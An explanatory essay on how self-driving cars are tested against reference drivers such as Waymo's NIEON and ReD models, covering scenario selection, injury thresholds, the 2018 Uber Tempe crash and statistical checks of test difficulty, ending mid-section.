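Waymo calls its model NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses the model in tests that put the car only in the responder role, where it must react to somebody else's surprising action. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real person drives like the model, since everybody looks away from the road sometimes.

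The model must specify when the driver reacts and what the driver then does. People react faster when a danger develops quickly, so a single fixed response time is too simple. According to The Robot Report, Waymo measures the response time from the moment something in the surroundings would surprise the driver, and lets its length vary with the situation. If another car is about to run a red light, for example, the surprise might begin when that car should be slowing down and isn't.

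To fit the response time, Waymo's researchers used recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. For each conflict they measured the ramp-up time, which runs from the start of the surprising event to the end of the stimulus, roughly when the danger has become plain. They then fitted a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Suppose, for illustration, that the intercept is 0.5 seconds and the slope is 0.6. If a pedestrian suddenly steps out and the ramp-up takes 0.3 seconds, the model responds after 0.68 seconds. If it gradually becomes clear that a driver won't stop at a red light and the ramp-up takes 2 seconds, the model responds after 1.7 seconds.

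Changing the intercept makes the reference driver respond faster or slower in every situation, much like choosing a quicker or slower person from the population. Waymo uses a smaller intercept when the other party is a pedestrian or a cyclist, so the car has to match a quicker driver. At 50 km/h, responding 0.2 seconds sooner gives the reference driver nearly 3 more metres to brake. Waymo chose the stricter standard because its cars drive in dense cities, where such conflicts are likely and can injure people severely.

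Waymo simulates three evasive manoeuvres for the reference driver: braking only, swerving left and swerving right. It then keeps the one with the best outcome. This gives the reference driver the benefit of hindsight, because a real driver has to choose before knowing the outcome.

### What the model did in real fatal crashes

Some evidence that NIEON is a demanding benchmark comes from crashes that killed people. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, took reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, they replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's surprising action, first with Waymo's system and then with NIEON. They had 16 conflicts to compare:

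| | NIEON | Waymo's system |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 10 (62.5%) | 12 (75%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 84% | 93% |

NIEON made five of the remaining six crashes less severe and did not change the other. An attentive driver would therefore have prevented most of these deadly crashes, though far from all. Waymo's system left 7 per cent of the serious-injury risk, less than half the 16 per cent that NIEON left.

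The difference is only two prevented crashes, and with 16 cases the 95 per cent range for Waymo's 75 per cent runs from about 48 to 93 per cent. Scanlon and colleagues also report that Waymo's system had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every simulated event. That can be true only of the crashes that NIEON failed to prevent, because a prevented crash leaves no injury risk to reduce. The sample also contains only conflicts in which a human driver failed. It omits any similar conflicts that other drivers in Chandler escaped, so the results don't show how NIEON would compare with ordinary drivers across all such conflicts.

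The study tests less than its title may suggest because, as Scanlon and colleagues point out, NIEON starts from whatever the tested system did before the conflict began, including its speed. Suppose the car passes a parked van at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead. The reference driver also starts at 50 km/h, so both hit the pedestrian, the comparison is a tie, and the car isn't penalised for failing to slow down beside the van. The car also gets no credit for caution, which can work against Waymo. Waymo (2022) reports that in an earlier study, its system prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing to let another car turn. Crashes avoided this early never become conflicts, so the comparison with NIEON excludes them.

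The reference driver approaches each scenario as the car does, so changing the software also changes the benchmark. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, Kusano and colleagues found that a new release braked earlier and harder than the old one, which had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions, but its earlier braking also changed when the reference driver began evasive action, and the release still met the criterion. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes.

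### Which crashes count as serious

Waymo compares the car with NIEON by the number of collisions and the number of serious-injury events. A collision is any contact with another road user, except when something hits only the rear of the car or hits it while it is standing still.

For serious injuries, Waymo calculates the probability that the impact would cause an injury of level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical scale of severity. It counts the crash as a serious-injury event if the probability reaches a threshold:

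| Who the car hits | Probability of serious injury |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 5% or more |
| A child on foot | 1.5% or more |
| Any other pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist | 10% or more |

The threshold for children is lower because the formulas that estimate injury risk from impact speed don't account for a pedestrian's age. A child is likely to be hurt more badly than they predict, since the lower part of the car hits more of the body. The 10 per cent threshold matches a severity level in ISO 26262, a general safety standard for vehicle electronics.

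A threshold discards information. A crash with a 9 per cent chance of seriously injuring a cyclist counts only as a collision, while one with an 11 per cent chance counts as a full serious-injury event. The threshold is also higher for adult pedestrians than for adult car occupants, which makes the test less strict about pedestrians in this respect, although it uses a quicker reference driver for them. Adding up the probabilities would avoid both problems, and Scanlon and colleagues' injury-risk percentages are closer to that approach.

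Both counts leave out the risk of a later collision. If the car swerves around a cyclist and stops in the adjacent lane, a lorry may run into it. Kusano and colleagues exclude this risk because estimating it would require predicting how the lorry driver behaves.

### Why the car must pass in each group

Waymo sorts its scenarios into safety groups by the type of conflict and the kind of road user involved. One group covers vehicles that cut across the car's path from the side, which would include a red-light runner. On both collisions and serious-injury events, the car has to do at least as well as NIEON in each safety group, in all vehicle scenarios combined, and in all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. Before driverless service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix, the company ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 safety groups, and the system met this criterion.

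A single total would let good results against cars offset collisions with cyclists. But almost any system would fail if it had to match NIEON in every scenario. Suppose the car and the reference driver are equally good, and each crashes in 10 per cent of 400 scenarios, independently of the other. Each will crash in about 36 scenarios where the other doesn't. NIEON's hindsight about which way to swerve makes some of the car's losses even harder to avoid. The simulator also adds a little noise. When Waymo repeated the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, a group's collision score changed by up to about 1.5 per cent of its scenarios, or six scenarios in a group of 400.

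Myers and Saigol object to a case-by-case rule for a different reason. They argue that it could force developers to copy the reference driver's way of making decisions, even if another way would be safer overall.

By contrast, *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) requires an automated car to handle each scenario that a skilled and attentive driver can handle safely. This is closer to most people's intuition. If a car hits a child when any attentive driver would have stopped, the child's family will not care how well the car did in the rest of the group. The paper calculates the probability that such a driver would fail to avoid each collision, which a team could use to decide which failures to investigate. If the car crashes where the reference driver would almost always have avoided the collision, engineers should find out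 why, even if the car passes the group as a whole.

Even when the car has to pass each group of scenarios separately, good results in one part of a group can make up for bad results in another. Suppose the group of vehicles cutting across has 400 scenarios, and NIEON crashes in 60 of them and the car in 55. The car passes because it crashes less often overall, but it could still have a serious weakness with red-light runners, crashing in 15 of the 50 scenarios that involve them when NIEON crashes in 5.

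The criterion also becomes stricter as the number of groups grows. A car exactly as good as NIEON would beat it in any one group about half the time, leaving ties aside, so its chance of doing so in all 35 would be about one in 34 billion. If "as good or better" is meant literally, a system that passes in every group must be clearly better than NIEON in most of them. But Kusano and colleagues also describe the target as "comparable or better", and what a pass shows depends heavily on how much worse than NIEON a system can be and still count as "comparable".

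### A reference driver that makes human mistakes

NIEON models the response time and the manoeuvre separately, and some applications of it require expert judgement. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) presents a newer model that combines the two. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo and the others at Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, for Reference Driver, and uses it to assess how well its system avoids crashes.

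Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to keep surprise low over time. The model applies it to driving in short, repeated steps:

1. It estimates where another car is and how fast it is moving from how large the car appears and how quickly that size changes. It can't detect very slow changes, so it notices a distant car's braking late, as people do.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other car, and favours those that obey the rules of the road until the other driver stops obeying them.
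3. It checks its current plan against these paths. The worse the plan looks, the faster a measure of surprise builds up.
4. When the surprise reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the best expected outcome. It weighs the risk of a crash against such things as harsh braking and leaving the lane.

In one simulation, the model took 0.6 seconds to detect that the car in front had begun to brake. Surprise took another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving the foot to the brake pedal took 0.2 seconds, so the total response time was 1.4 seconds.

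The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that drifts into the lane. They then tested it without further adjustment on a third, in which a car turns right on a red light into the driver's path. They compared it with 26 people in a driving simulator for each of two versions of this third situation. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. Both the people and the model usually avoided the turning car when it had first stopped at the line, but often crashed when it came round the corner without stopping.

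The model reproduces human failures in other situations too. When an oncoming car drifted across at a medium angle, most people in the simulator hit it, and the model did too in 82.3 per cent of runs. Having it evaluate ten times as many plans reduced the collision rate to 51.6 per cent. A version with no uncertainty about the other car's path avoided every collision, but Schumann and colleagues point out that this depended on how the scene unfolded. If the oncoming car had returned to its own lane, an early swerve could have caused a crash.

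A model that reproduces human failures is a good model of people, but not necessarily a good standard for a machine. A self-driving car that crashed in 80 per cent of the medium-angle cases would match this reference driver, even though a computer can consider far more plans than a person in the same time. NIEON might set a harder test in those cases, because it gets the best of three manoeuvres after the fact. But Waymo says the new model can show how a good driver avoids getting into a conflict at all, which NIEON can't do because it inherits the car's approach. A reference driver with that ability could slow down beside the parked van and reveal the fault in a car that doesn't.

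The published evidence isn't yet broad enough for that. All three test situations involve one other vehicle, which doesn't react to what the model does. The model doesn't realistically limit how well people perceive movement across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street, and it leaves out fog, darkness and glare. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and note that the model may not transfer to countries with different driving habits. Its fit to human behaviour is sensitive to a few hand-set values, especially the cost it assigns to a collision.

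### When a company designs its own benchmark

Waymo builds the reference driver, chooses how quickly it responds, defines the safety groups, sets the injury thresholds and runs the simulations. Each choice may be reasonable, but the company has an interest in the result. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that changing the intercept changes how strict the test is, and that Waymo tightens its targets over time. But they don't give the values, so an outsider can't work out how strict the test was when the system passed.

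*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* found that the estimated share of preventable collisions depends strongly on which model of a human driver the researchers use. The paper suggests putting real people in a driving simulator and tuning the models to match how they drive, as Waymo and Delft have since done for a few situations.

A fair benchmark can also miss part of what safe driving requires. *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022) objects that driving well is different from not making avoidable mistakes. Reconstructed crashes show how the car would do in place of a person who failed. They can't show mistakes that only a machine would make, such as braking for a shadow or steering towards an object it has misread, because no person had those crashes. Kusano and colleagues leave sensor failures and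 similar faults to other tests, so a pass against NIEON doesn't cover them.

Waymo has responded to the charge that it marks its own work by publishing its methods, and it says it is working with regulators and the standards body SAE towards agreement on reference models. It has also released research code for the new model, under a licence that allows academic benchmarking but not commercial use. Outside researchers can use the code to check whether the published model behaves like a person, but they would also need Waymo's scenarios and results to check whether its cars beat the model. A regulator could remove most of the conflict of interest by fixing the reference driver's settings, the groups and the injury thresholds before the company runs the test, and by adding scenarios that the company has not seen.

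## Choosing the hard cases

A comparison with a reference driver covers only the scenarios in the test set. If the set contains no scooter riders, a car that can't predict their behavior may still pass in every safety group. Waymo has published an unusually full account of how it fills its scenario library, and Kusano and colleagues describe the selection in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

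### From the operating domain to a list of conflicts

The team first writes a description of the operating domain, because this determines which situations the car can encounter. For example, if the car will never turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, the team can leave out every scenario that includes such a turn.

The team then combines the elements of a conflict systematically. Waymo does this with a fixed vocabulary that covers the kind of road user (such as a car, heavy vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian), where each party starts and ends, what manoeuvre it makes, which signs or signals apply, and road features such as a shared turning lane. Combining these terms produces cases that nobody would have thought to write down, but it also produces a great many cases. Four kinds of road user, six manoeuvres for them, five for the self-driving car, four kinds of junction control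 and three road layouts alone make 1,440 combinations.

Many of these combinations can't lead to a conflict, so the team removes them. For example, if the automated car and an oncoming car both turn right, they leave the junction in opposite directions and their paths never cross. This step needs care, because a combination that looks impossible may just be illegal. People cross the road where there is no crossing, and some ride scooters against the traffic.

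Next, the team checks the list against records of real crashes, to confirm that it includes every known type. Waymo uses national databases of fatal crashes, police-reported crashes and crashes that specialists have investigated. It assumes that people will make the same mistakes around automated cars as they make around each other. But these records contain little about the seconds before impact, and many crashes are missing from them. Waymo therefore adds recordings of crashes and near-crashes from dashcams and from a large study that fitted cameras and sensors to ordinary drivers' cars. The recordings also show how fast people travel and how hard they brake, which engineers need to know to turn a description into a concrete scenario.

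The team also looks for factors that make a conflict harder, such as a blocked view, a steep hill or a low sun. In a test where a car pulls out of a driveway into the automated car's path, the automated car should be in the nearest lane. It hardly matters whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five, so one version is enough. The engineers vary the parked vehicles that hide the driveway and the traffic that blocks the way into the next lane, because both affect how hard the conflict is.

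Waymo doesn't test every appearance of every object, which would make the library hundreds or thousands of times larger. It tests separately whether the sensors and software recognise different kinds of object, and assumes that a car that avoids one van will avoid another. It sometimes repeats the whole set under a new condition. Before the launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, for example, it reran every scenario in simulated light fog.

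Finally, road testing shows what the list has missed. When a test driver takes over from the software, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. If somebody else's surprising action leads to a collision in the simulation, they look for a matching scenario in the library. Before that launch, Waymo reviewed 419 such events and found no match for 106 of them, or 25 per cent. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the library didn't include. Waymo added scenarios to cover the unmatched events.

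Kusano and colleagues take this result to show that the library already covered most of the conflicts. It is also a warning, because a company with more than ten years of road testing had followed all the earlier steps and still missed one in four of the conflicts in this review. Adding the 106 improved the library but did not show how much is still missing. To find out, the team would have to check the next batch of takeovers against the enlarged library. If only 5 per cent had no match, the gap would have shrunk. An outsider could learn more from a series of such figures than from the number of scenarios.

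### From Chandler to San Francisco

A list of speed limits and road features leaves out much of what makes a dense city difficult to drive in. Waymo's first driverless service ran in Chandler, Arizona, and neighbouring suburbs. Judged by such a list, San Francisco and central Phoenix looked easier in some respects. The highest speed limit in the operating domain fell from 45 to 30 miles per hour, and there were no roundabouts or tunnels. The main addition was junctions with light-rail tracks.

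Waymo kept the conflicts that drivers meet in any town, such as red-light runners and pedestrians who appear from behind parked vehicles. It then looked for differences in data from its own cars, which test drivers had taken through the new areas. Conflicts themselves were too rare in these data to count, so the engineers counted conditions that can lead to them:

| Condition | New areas compared with Chandler | Tests added |
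|---|---|---|
| More than 20 pedestrians within 10 seconds | 50 times as likely (San Francisco) | A person or group breaks out of a crowd into the car's path |
| Scooter or skateboard rider within 3 metres, moving faster than 5 metres a second | 17 times as frequent | A rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or rides the wrong way along the road |
| Street parking | 34% more, with more double parking | A pedestrian appears from behind a double-parked vehicle, or jumps from the back of a delivery truck |

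The new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians overall. In a crowd, the software has to track each person separately and react quickly when one steps into the road. Waymo staged this situation at crosswalks and between junctions, with the automated car going straight or turning.

Scooter riders are difficult because they look much like people on foot. If the software mistakes a rider moving at 5 metres a second for a pedestrian walking at 1.5, its prediction will be off by 3.5 metres after one second, which is about the width of a lane. The Chandler library already had riders who behaved like vehicles on the road and riders who crossed at crosswalks like pedestrians, but it had too few who switched between the two. For one of the new tests, the staff parked a pickup truck near the junction to hide the rider.

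The library also had many examples of pedestrians stepping out from behind vehicles parked at the kerb. But a double-parked truck stands in a traffic lane, so someone who jumps out of the back may land directly in the automated car's path.

### A library without frequencies

In the finished set of more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent involved a pedestrian or a cyclist. That share is not an estimate of how common such conflicts are on the streets of San Francisco, because Waymo does not weight scenarios by how often they occur. Kusano and colleagues explain that the purpose is to check that the car can respond safely to each kind of conflict, not to estimate a crash rate.

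Waymo couldn't use the measured differences between the cities to weight the tests in the library, because those differences are in how often conditions occur, and the tests are of conflicts. Crowds may be 50 times as likely in San Francisco, but people don't necessarily step out of them into the road 50 times as often. To weight the crowd tests, Waymo would need to know how many people step into the road per thousand crowds.

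Without weights, the overall score depends on which scenarios the engineers include. Suppose a car crashes in 30 of 1,000 scenarios, or 3 per cent. The team then adds 200 crowd scenarios, and the car crashes in 20 of them. Its score is now 50 in 1,200, or 4.2 per cent, although the software is the same. So no one can use the score to predict how many crashes a fleet will have, to tell which of two cities is safer for the car, or to rank two companies that have different libraries. Engineers can still compare two software versions, or the car and the reference driver, on the same scenarios, but even then the size of the difference depends on the mix of scenarios.

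Kusano and colleagues call the library a "representative sample" of these conflicts, by which they mean that it has examples of each kind the car might reasonably meet, regardless of how common each kind is on the road.

### What each source of cases misses

Waymo draws on several sources because each has gaps that another may fill:

| Source | What it contributes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
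| Crash records | Real human errors and their consequences | Unreported crashes, conflicts that people escaped, the last seconds before impact, and mistakes that only a machine would make |
| Near-crash recordings | Speeds, distances and reactions | Very rare conflicts, and places outside the study |
| Expert imagination | Situations that nobody has recorded yet | Whatever the experts don't think of |
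| The company's own driving | Surprises from the actual operating domain | Rare events, and places where the cars haven't been |
| Formal hazard analysis | A methodical search for what could go wrong | Anything outside its categories, and how likely each item is |

Experts tend to imagine vivid cases, such as Google's example of a person bursting out of a roadside toilet. Formal hazard analysis is duller but more thorough. Analysts take each element of a scene and ask what would happen if there were none of it, too much or too little. For light, this gives darkness, glare and dusk. The resulting list may contain a thousand hazards, with no indication of which ones will ever hurt anyone.

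Some failures in recorded driving are hard to find because teams usually search for events such as a takeover by the test driver. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian who then waits at the kerb, the driver has no reason to take over, and the search misses the failure.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when its sensors first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and its designers had also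 limited how quickly the braking could build up. Even within those limits, the car had enough time to stop, because it needed about 41 metres, a distance it covered in a little over two seconds.

But the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. It predicted an object's path from its past movement and a typical goal for its class, but discarded the past movement whenever the class changed. When it classified her as a vehicle, it might predict that she would continue along her lane, and when it classified her as an unknown object, it treated her as stationary.

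The software placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its designers, worried about false alarms, had made it wait one second before any emergency braking. By then the crash was unavoidable, and they had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Even if the software had classified her correctly, it would not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned a goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. Uber had plenty of evidence that people cross elsewhere. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company even used motorised dummies on a closed course to train those drivers for this hard case, but it had not designed the software to account for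 jaywalkers.

Local crash records would not have revealed the omission, because that stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years. The fleet had encountered jaywalkers, but an encounter does not end in a crash if the test driver brakes or the pedestrian waits. A systematic list of scenarios would almost automatically have included a pedestrian who starts at the side of the road and crosses the lane where there is no crosswalk.

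A single test of that kind might still have missed the fault. The software could predict a crossing from a person's movement as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, so it might have stopped for an ordinary pedestrian dummy in the middle of the block. The bicycle at the woman's side probably made her harder to classify, and because the software discarded data on her movement, it failed to predict that she would cross. To expose the fault, a test would have needed a pedestrian with a bicycle crossing in the middle of the block.

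The omission only partly explains her death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers also contributed. The crash is therefore evidence about both the software and the driver, who was there because developers expect unfinished software to have gaps.

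Uber later changed the software so that it treated jaywalking as a possible goal and kept an object's history when the object's class changed. It also removed the one-second wait. When the company simulated the crash with the new version, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. That made the crash a useful regression test. But the engineers made these changes with this crash in mind, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of behaviour they might have left out.

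### Known and unknown hazards

No sensor or system reported a failure on the drive in Tempe. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with this kind of danger, where harm can occur although nothing has broken, either because the design doesn't cover a situation or because the technology can't handle it. Its subject is called "safety of the intended functionality". Malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller, are covered by a separate standard, ISO 26262.

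ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A red-light runner whom the car reliably avoids | A red-light runner whom it often hits |
| **Unknown** | An odd situation that nobody has listed but the car would handle | Light haze that makes perception fail, before anyone has noticed |

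The aim is to shrink both hazardous categories until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers reduce the known hazards by improving the design or by restricting the operating domain, such as by not driving in fog. They must find an unknown hazard, such as the haze problem, before they can do either.

A hard test set can contain only known scenarios. Kusano and colleagues link their selection to the standard's aim of covering known hazardous scenarios as fully as possible. To find unknown ones, Waymo relies mainly on other methods, including automated searches and "simulated deployments", in which it runs new software on large amounts of previously recorded driving. It can then add any dangerous scenarios it finds to the library.

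A scenario is known in a useful sense only if somebody has recorded it where the designers and testers will act on it. Before the Tempe crash, for example, the test drivers and their trainers knew about jaywalkers, but the path prediction was not designed to account for them properly.

### From hazardous images to moving scenes

An early way to test for known hazards was to collect difficult photographs. In *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues applied formal hazard analysis to software that labels every pixel of a road image as road, car, person and so on. They started from a checklist of more than 1,000 things that can go wrong in computer vision, kept those that applied to single road images, and grouped them under ten headings. The headings included blur, glare, darkness, fog or rain, dirt on the windscreen, and objects that partly hide one another.

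They then searched dashcam videos from around the world for frames that showed these hazards, and marked each hazard in each frame as absent, low or high. They compared the software's results at the different levels to estimate how much each hazard harmed its performance. A score of 0.5 for glare, for example, means glare cut performance by half. These scores were more useful than a single average because engineers could see which weakness to work on.

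The hidden test set had 141 ordinary road images and 15 on which the software should recognise that it can't give a reliable answer, such as an upside-down street and the inside of an aquarium. Some of the comparisons were bound to be rough because so few images were spread over ten hazards at three levels. A larger set of photographs would still test only whether the software labels a scene correctly, not whether the car would brake in time. It also would not have revealed that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier movement, because a photograph doesn't record how someone moved before it was taken.

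Later studies have checked image collections against the operating domain and tested whole vehicles. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* reviewed eight sets of pedestrian images published between 2010 and 2020. Three included rain, but none had snow, fog or smoke. Three included night-time pictures but did not record whether the headlights were on low or high beam. None of the eight recorded whether the car was going straight or manoeuvring, such as turning.

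Hsu then tested collision warnings in eleven vehicles on a track, using a dummy that crossed from either side, stood still or walked away. Each vehicle was tested in daylight and on an unlit track at night, with low beam and with high beam. Results with high beam were similar to those in daylight, but night-time results as a whole varied much more. The vehicles showed no common pattern, and the same vehicle could behave inconsistently when the light or the dummy's direction changed. These were driver-assistance systems, so the results don't carry over to driverless cars, but they suggest that testing darkness and walking direction separately may miss a weakness that appears only when they combine.

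Each scenario in Waymo's library contains the movement of everyone involved, and the simulated car reacts to it. Most of the scenarios use sensor recordings from a test track, so engineers test recognition, prediction and braking together.

### Finding the gaps

Coverage is the share of relevant kinds of situation that a test set includes. To calculate it, engineers first need a list of those situations. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* divides the list into the setting, which is the road layout and traffic pattern, and how road users move, including their starting positions and speeds. A test set with every type of junction can therefore have poor coverage if all its pedestrians walk at the same pace.

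Developers of self-driving cars borrowed coverage-driven verification, a method for finding gaps in testing, from chip designers. Engineers choose the dimensions that matter, such as road user, manoeuvre, road layout, light, weather and obstruction, and list the possible values of each. They generate scenarios partly at random, count how often each combination of values has occurred, and run more tests on those with too few runs or too many failures.

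Nobody can test every combination. Six dimensions with five values each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Engineers usually start with pairs of values, such as a scooter rider in the dark, and let everything else vary at random. Six dimensions make 15 pairs of dimensions, each with 25 pairs of values, so there are only 375 pairs of values to cover, and each scenario covers 15 of them. If all values are equally likely, 100 random scenarios will miss a given pair of values with a probability of (24/25)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7 per cent, and will miss about six of the 375.

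An invented extract from the results might look like this, with a target of 50 runs for each pair:

| Road user | Condition | Runs | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on foot | Daylight | 62 | 1 |
| Scooter rider | View blocked | 12 | 4 |
| Person pushing a bicycle | Night | 0 | – |

The team should write tests for the empty row first. The scooter row also needs more runs, because four crashes in twelve could mean a serious weakness or bad luck.

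A test set that covers every pair of values can still miss combinations of three or more. The Tempe crash combined at least three elements: a crossing away from a crosswalk, a person pushing a bicycle, and darkness. In the same example, any given combination of three values has a 45 per cent chance of being absent from 100 random scenarios.

Coverage methods assume that a car which completes a manoeuvre from one starting point would also complete it from any point along the way. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports tests of eight openly available driving systems, most of which did not behave this consistently. With such a system, one successful run is weak evidence of how it will handle similar situations, so the team needs more runs for each combination.

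The most serious limitation is that the coverage percentage depends on the list of values. If nobody lists people pushing bicycles, a test set without any can reach 100 per cent coverage. Conflicts on the road can reveal missing values that counting the tests can't. For each of Waymo's 106 unmatched events, engineers should therefore ask whether the library only lacked an example or the vocabulary couldn't describe what happened. If the vocabulary couldn't describe it, they have to add a term and generate the combinations again, because the new term may combine dangerously with many of the old ones.

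## Building each test at a useful difficulty

After engineers choose a hazard for the test set, they have to choose the speeds, distances and timings for each test. A test that every system passes, or that every system fails, doesn't help them tell a good system from a bad one.

### Three levels of scenario

Engineers often describe a scenario at three levels of detail, a scheme that came from the German research project PEGASUS and that Kusano and colleagues use at Waymo. A functional scenario describes the event in words. A logical scenario names the quantities that can vary, called parameters, and gives a range for each. A concrete scenario fixes every value. For the red-light runner, with invented numbers, the three levels might look like this:

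| Level | Red-light runner |
|---|---|
| Functional | A driver runs a red light and crosses the path of the automated car, which has a green |
| Logical | Automated car: 9 to 13.4 metres a second. Other car: 8 to 20 metres a second. Warning time: 0.5 to 4 seconds. Lorry blocking the view: yes or no |
| Concrete | Automated car: 13.4 metres a second. Other car: 15 metres a second. Warning time: 1.6 seconds. No lorry |

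The warning time starts when it becomes visible that the other driver won't stop. It ends when the automated car would reach the other car's path if it kept its speed.

Crash reports are a natural source of functional scenarios, but turning them into tests by hand is slow. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, automated the work with a language model. The model reads the written summary and sketch of a crash from a US government database, fills in a structured description of the weather, the road, the vehicles and the traffic rule that somebody broke, and checks the description against the report. A template then turns the description into a simulator program, which can draw uncertain values such as speeds and positions from a range. One report can therefore produce thousands of concrete scenarios.

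The model's descriptions matched those prepared by people every time on the weather and the road, 98 per cent of the time on the vehicles' movements and 97 per cent on the broken rules. In 2,000 variations, the simulations consistently reproduced the intended violations, such as running a red light. This is good evidence that the tests match the reports. But a written report seldom contains the exact timings that make a test easy or hard, so engineers still have to choose sensible ranges for them. The descriptions also allow only cars and trucks as road users, so they cannot include a pedestrian behind a van.

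Engineers can't run every concrete scenario within a logical scenario. Suppose the red-light runner has eight parameters and they try ten values of each, which makes 100 million tests. At 20 seconds of computing per test, 10,000 computers would need a little over two days. Two more parameters would raise the total to 10 billion tests, which would take more than seven months for this one functional scenario. Waymo wants to finish its whole evaluation within several weeks of choosing a candidate version of the software. It therefore runs a limited number of concrete scenarios for each hazard and prefers covering more hazards to testing more values of each parameter.

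### Which timings are useful

A short calculation shows which of those values to choose. Suppose a car travels at speed *v*, its driver takes *r* seconds to respond, and it then brakes at a rate *b*:

stopping distance = *v* × *r* + *v*²/2*b*

At 13.4 metres a second (30 miles per hour) and a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, the braking alone takes 12.8 metres. A driver who responds in 0.5 seconds covers another 6.7 metres first and needs 19.5 metres in all. A driver who responds in 1 second needs 26.2 metres. Dividing these distances by the speed gives the shortest warning time with which each driver can stop:

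shortest warning time = *r* + *v*/2*b*

This is 1.46 seconds for the faster driver and 1.96 for the slower one. The table shows what happens at different warning times:

| Warning time | Distance to the other car's path | Driver who responds in 0.5 s | Driver who responds in 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6.7 m | Arrives at 30 mph | Arrives at 30 mph |
| 1.0 s | 13.4 m | Arrives at 21 mph | Arrives at 30 mph |
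| 1.6 s | 21.4 m | Stops 1.9 m short | Arrives at 18 mph |
| 1.8 s | 24.1 m | Stops 4.6 m short | Arrives at 12 mph |
| 2.0 s | 26.8 m | Stops 7.3 m short | Stops 0.6 m short |
| 4.0 s | 53.6 m | Stops 34 m short | Stops 27 m short |

A four-second warning gives both drivers ample time to stop, but with less than 1.46 seconds, neither can. One driver stops and the other crashes only when the warning is between 1.46 and 1.96 seconds, so if a team spread 100 tests evenly between 0 and 5 seconds, only about ten would have that result.

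Some tests that neither driver can pass are still useful. With one second of warning, both drivers crash, but the faster one has slowed to 21 miles per hour and the slower one hasn't begun to brake, so the test separates them if the team scores the severity of the crash. With half a second of warning, even severity doesn't separate them. Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on the driver. A machine that responded in 0.2 seconds could stop with 1.16 seconds of warning, so a set that leaves out every test a good human would fail can't show that the machine reacts faster than the human.

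The calculation assumes that the other car stays in the way. A real red-light runner travelling at 13.4 metres a second clears the automated car's path in about half a second. The automated car therefore only has to delay its arrival by half a second, but this lowers the two limits by less than a tenth of a second. The road surface matters much more. If the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, the limits rise to 2.18 and 2.68 seconds, and both drivers would fail the two-second test that they passed in the dry. Engineers who add rain to an existing set therefore have to choose the timings again, or useful tests may become impossible.

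### Checking that a group of tests can separate drivers

Real scenarios are too varied for one formula, so Waymo checks their difficulty statistically. It speeds up or slows down its reference driver's responses in fixed steps and runs each version through the scenarios in a safety group. If the crash rates differ by more than chance would explain, Waymo can use the group to distinguish drivers who respond quickly from those who respond slowly. Otherwise, it collects more scenarios for that group.

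The check is a z-test. If the faster driver crashes in a share *p* of *n* scenarios and the slower driver in a share *q*, then:

z = (*q* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

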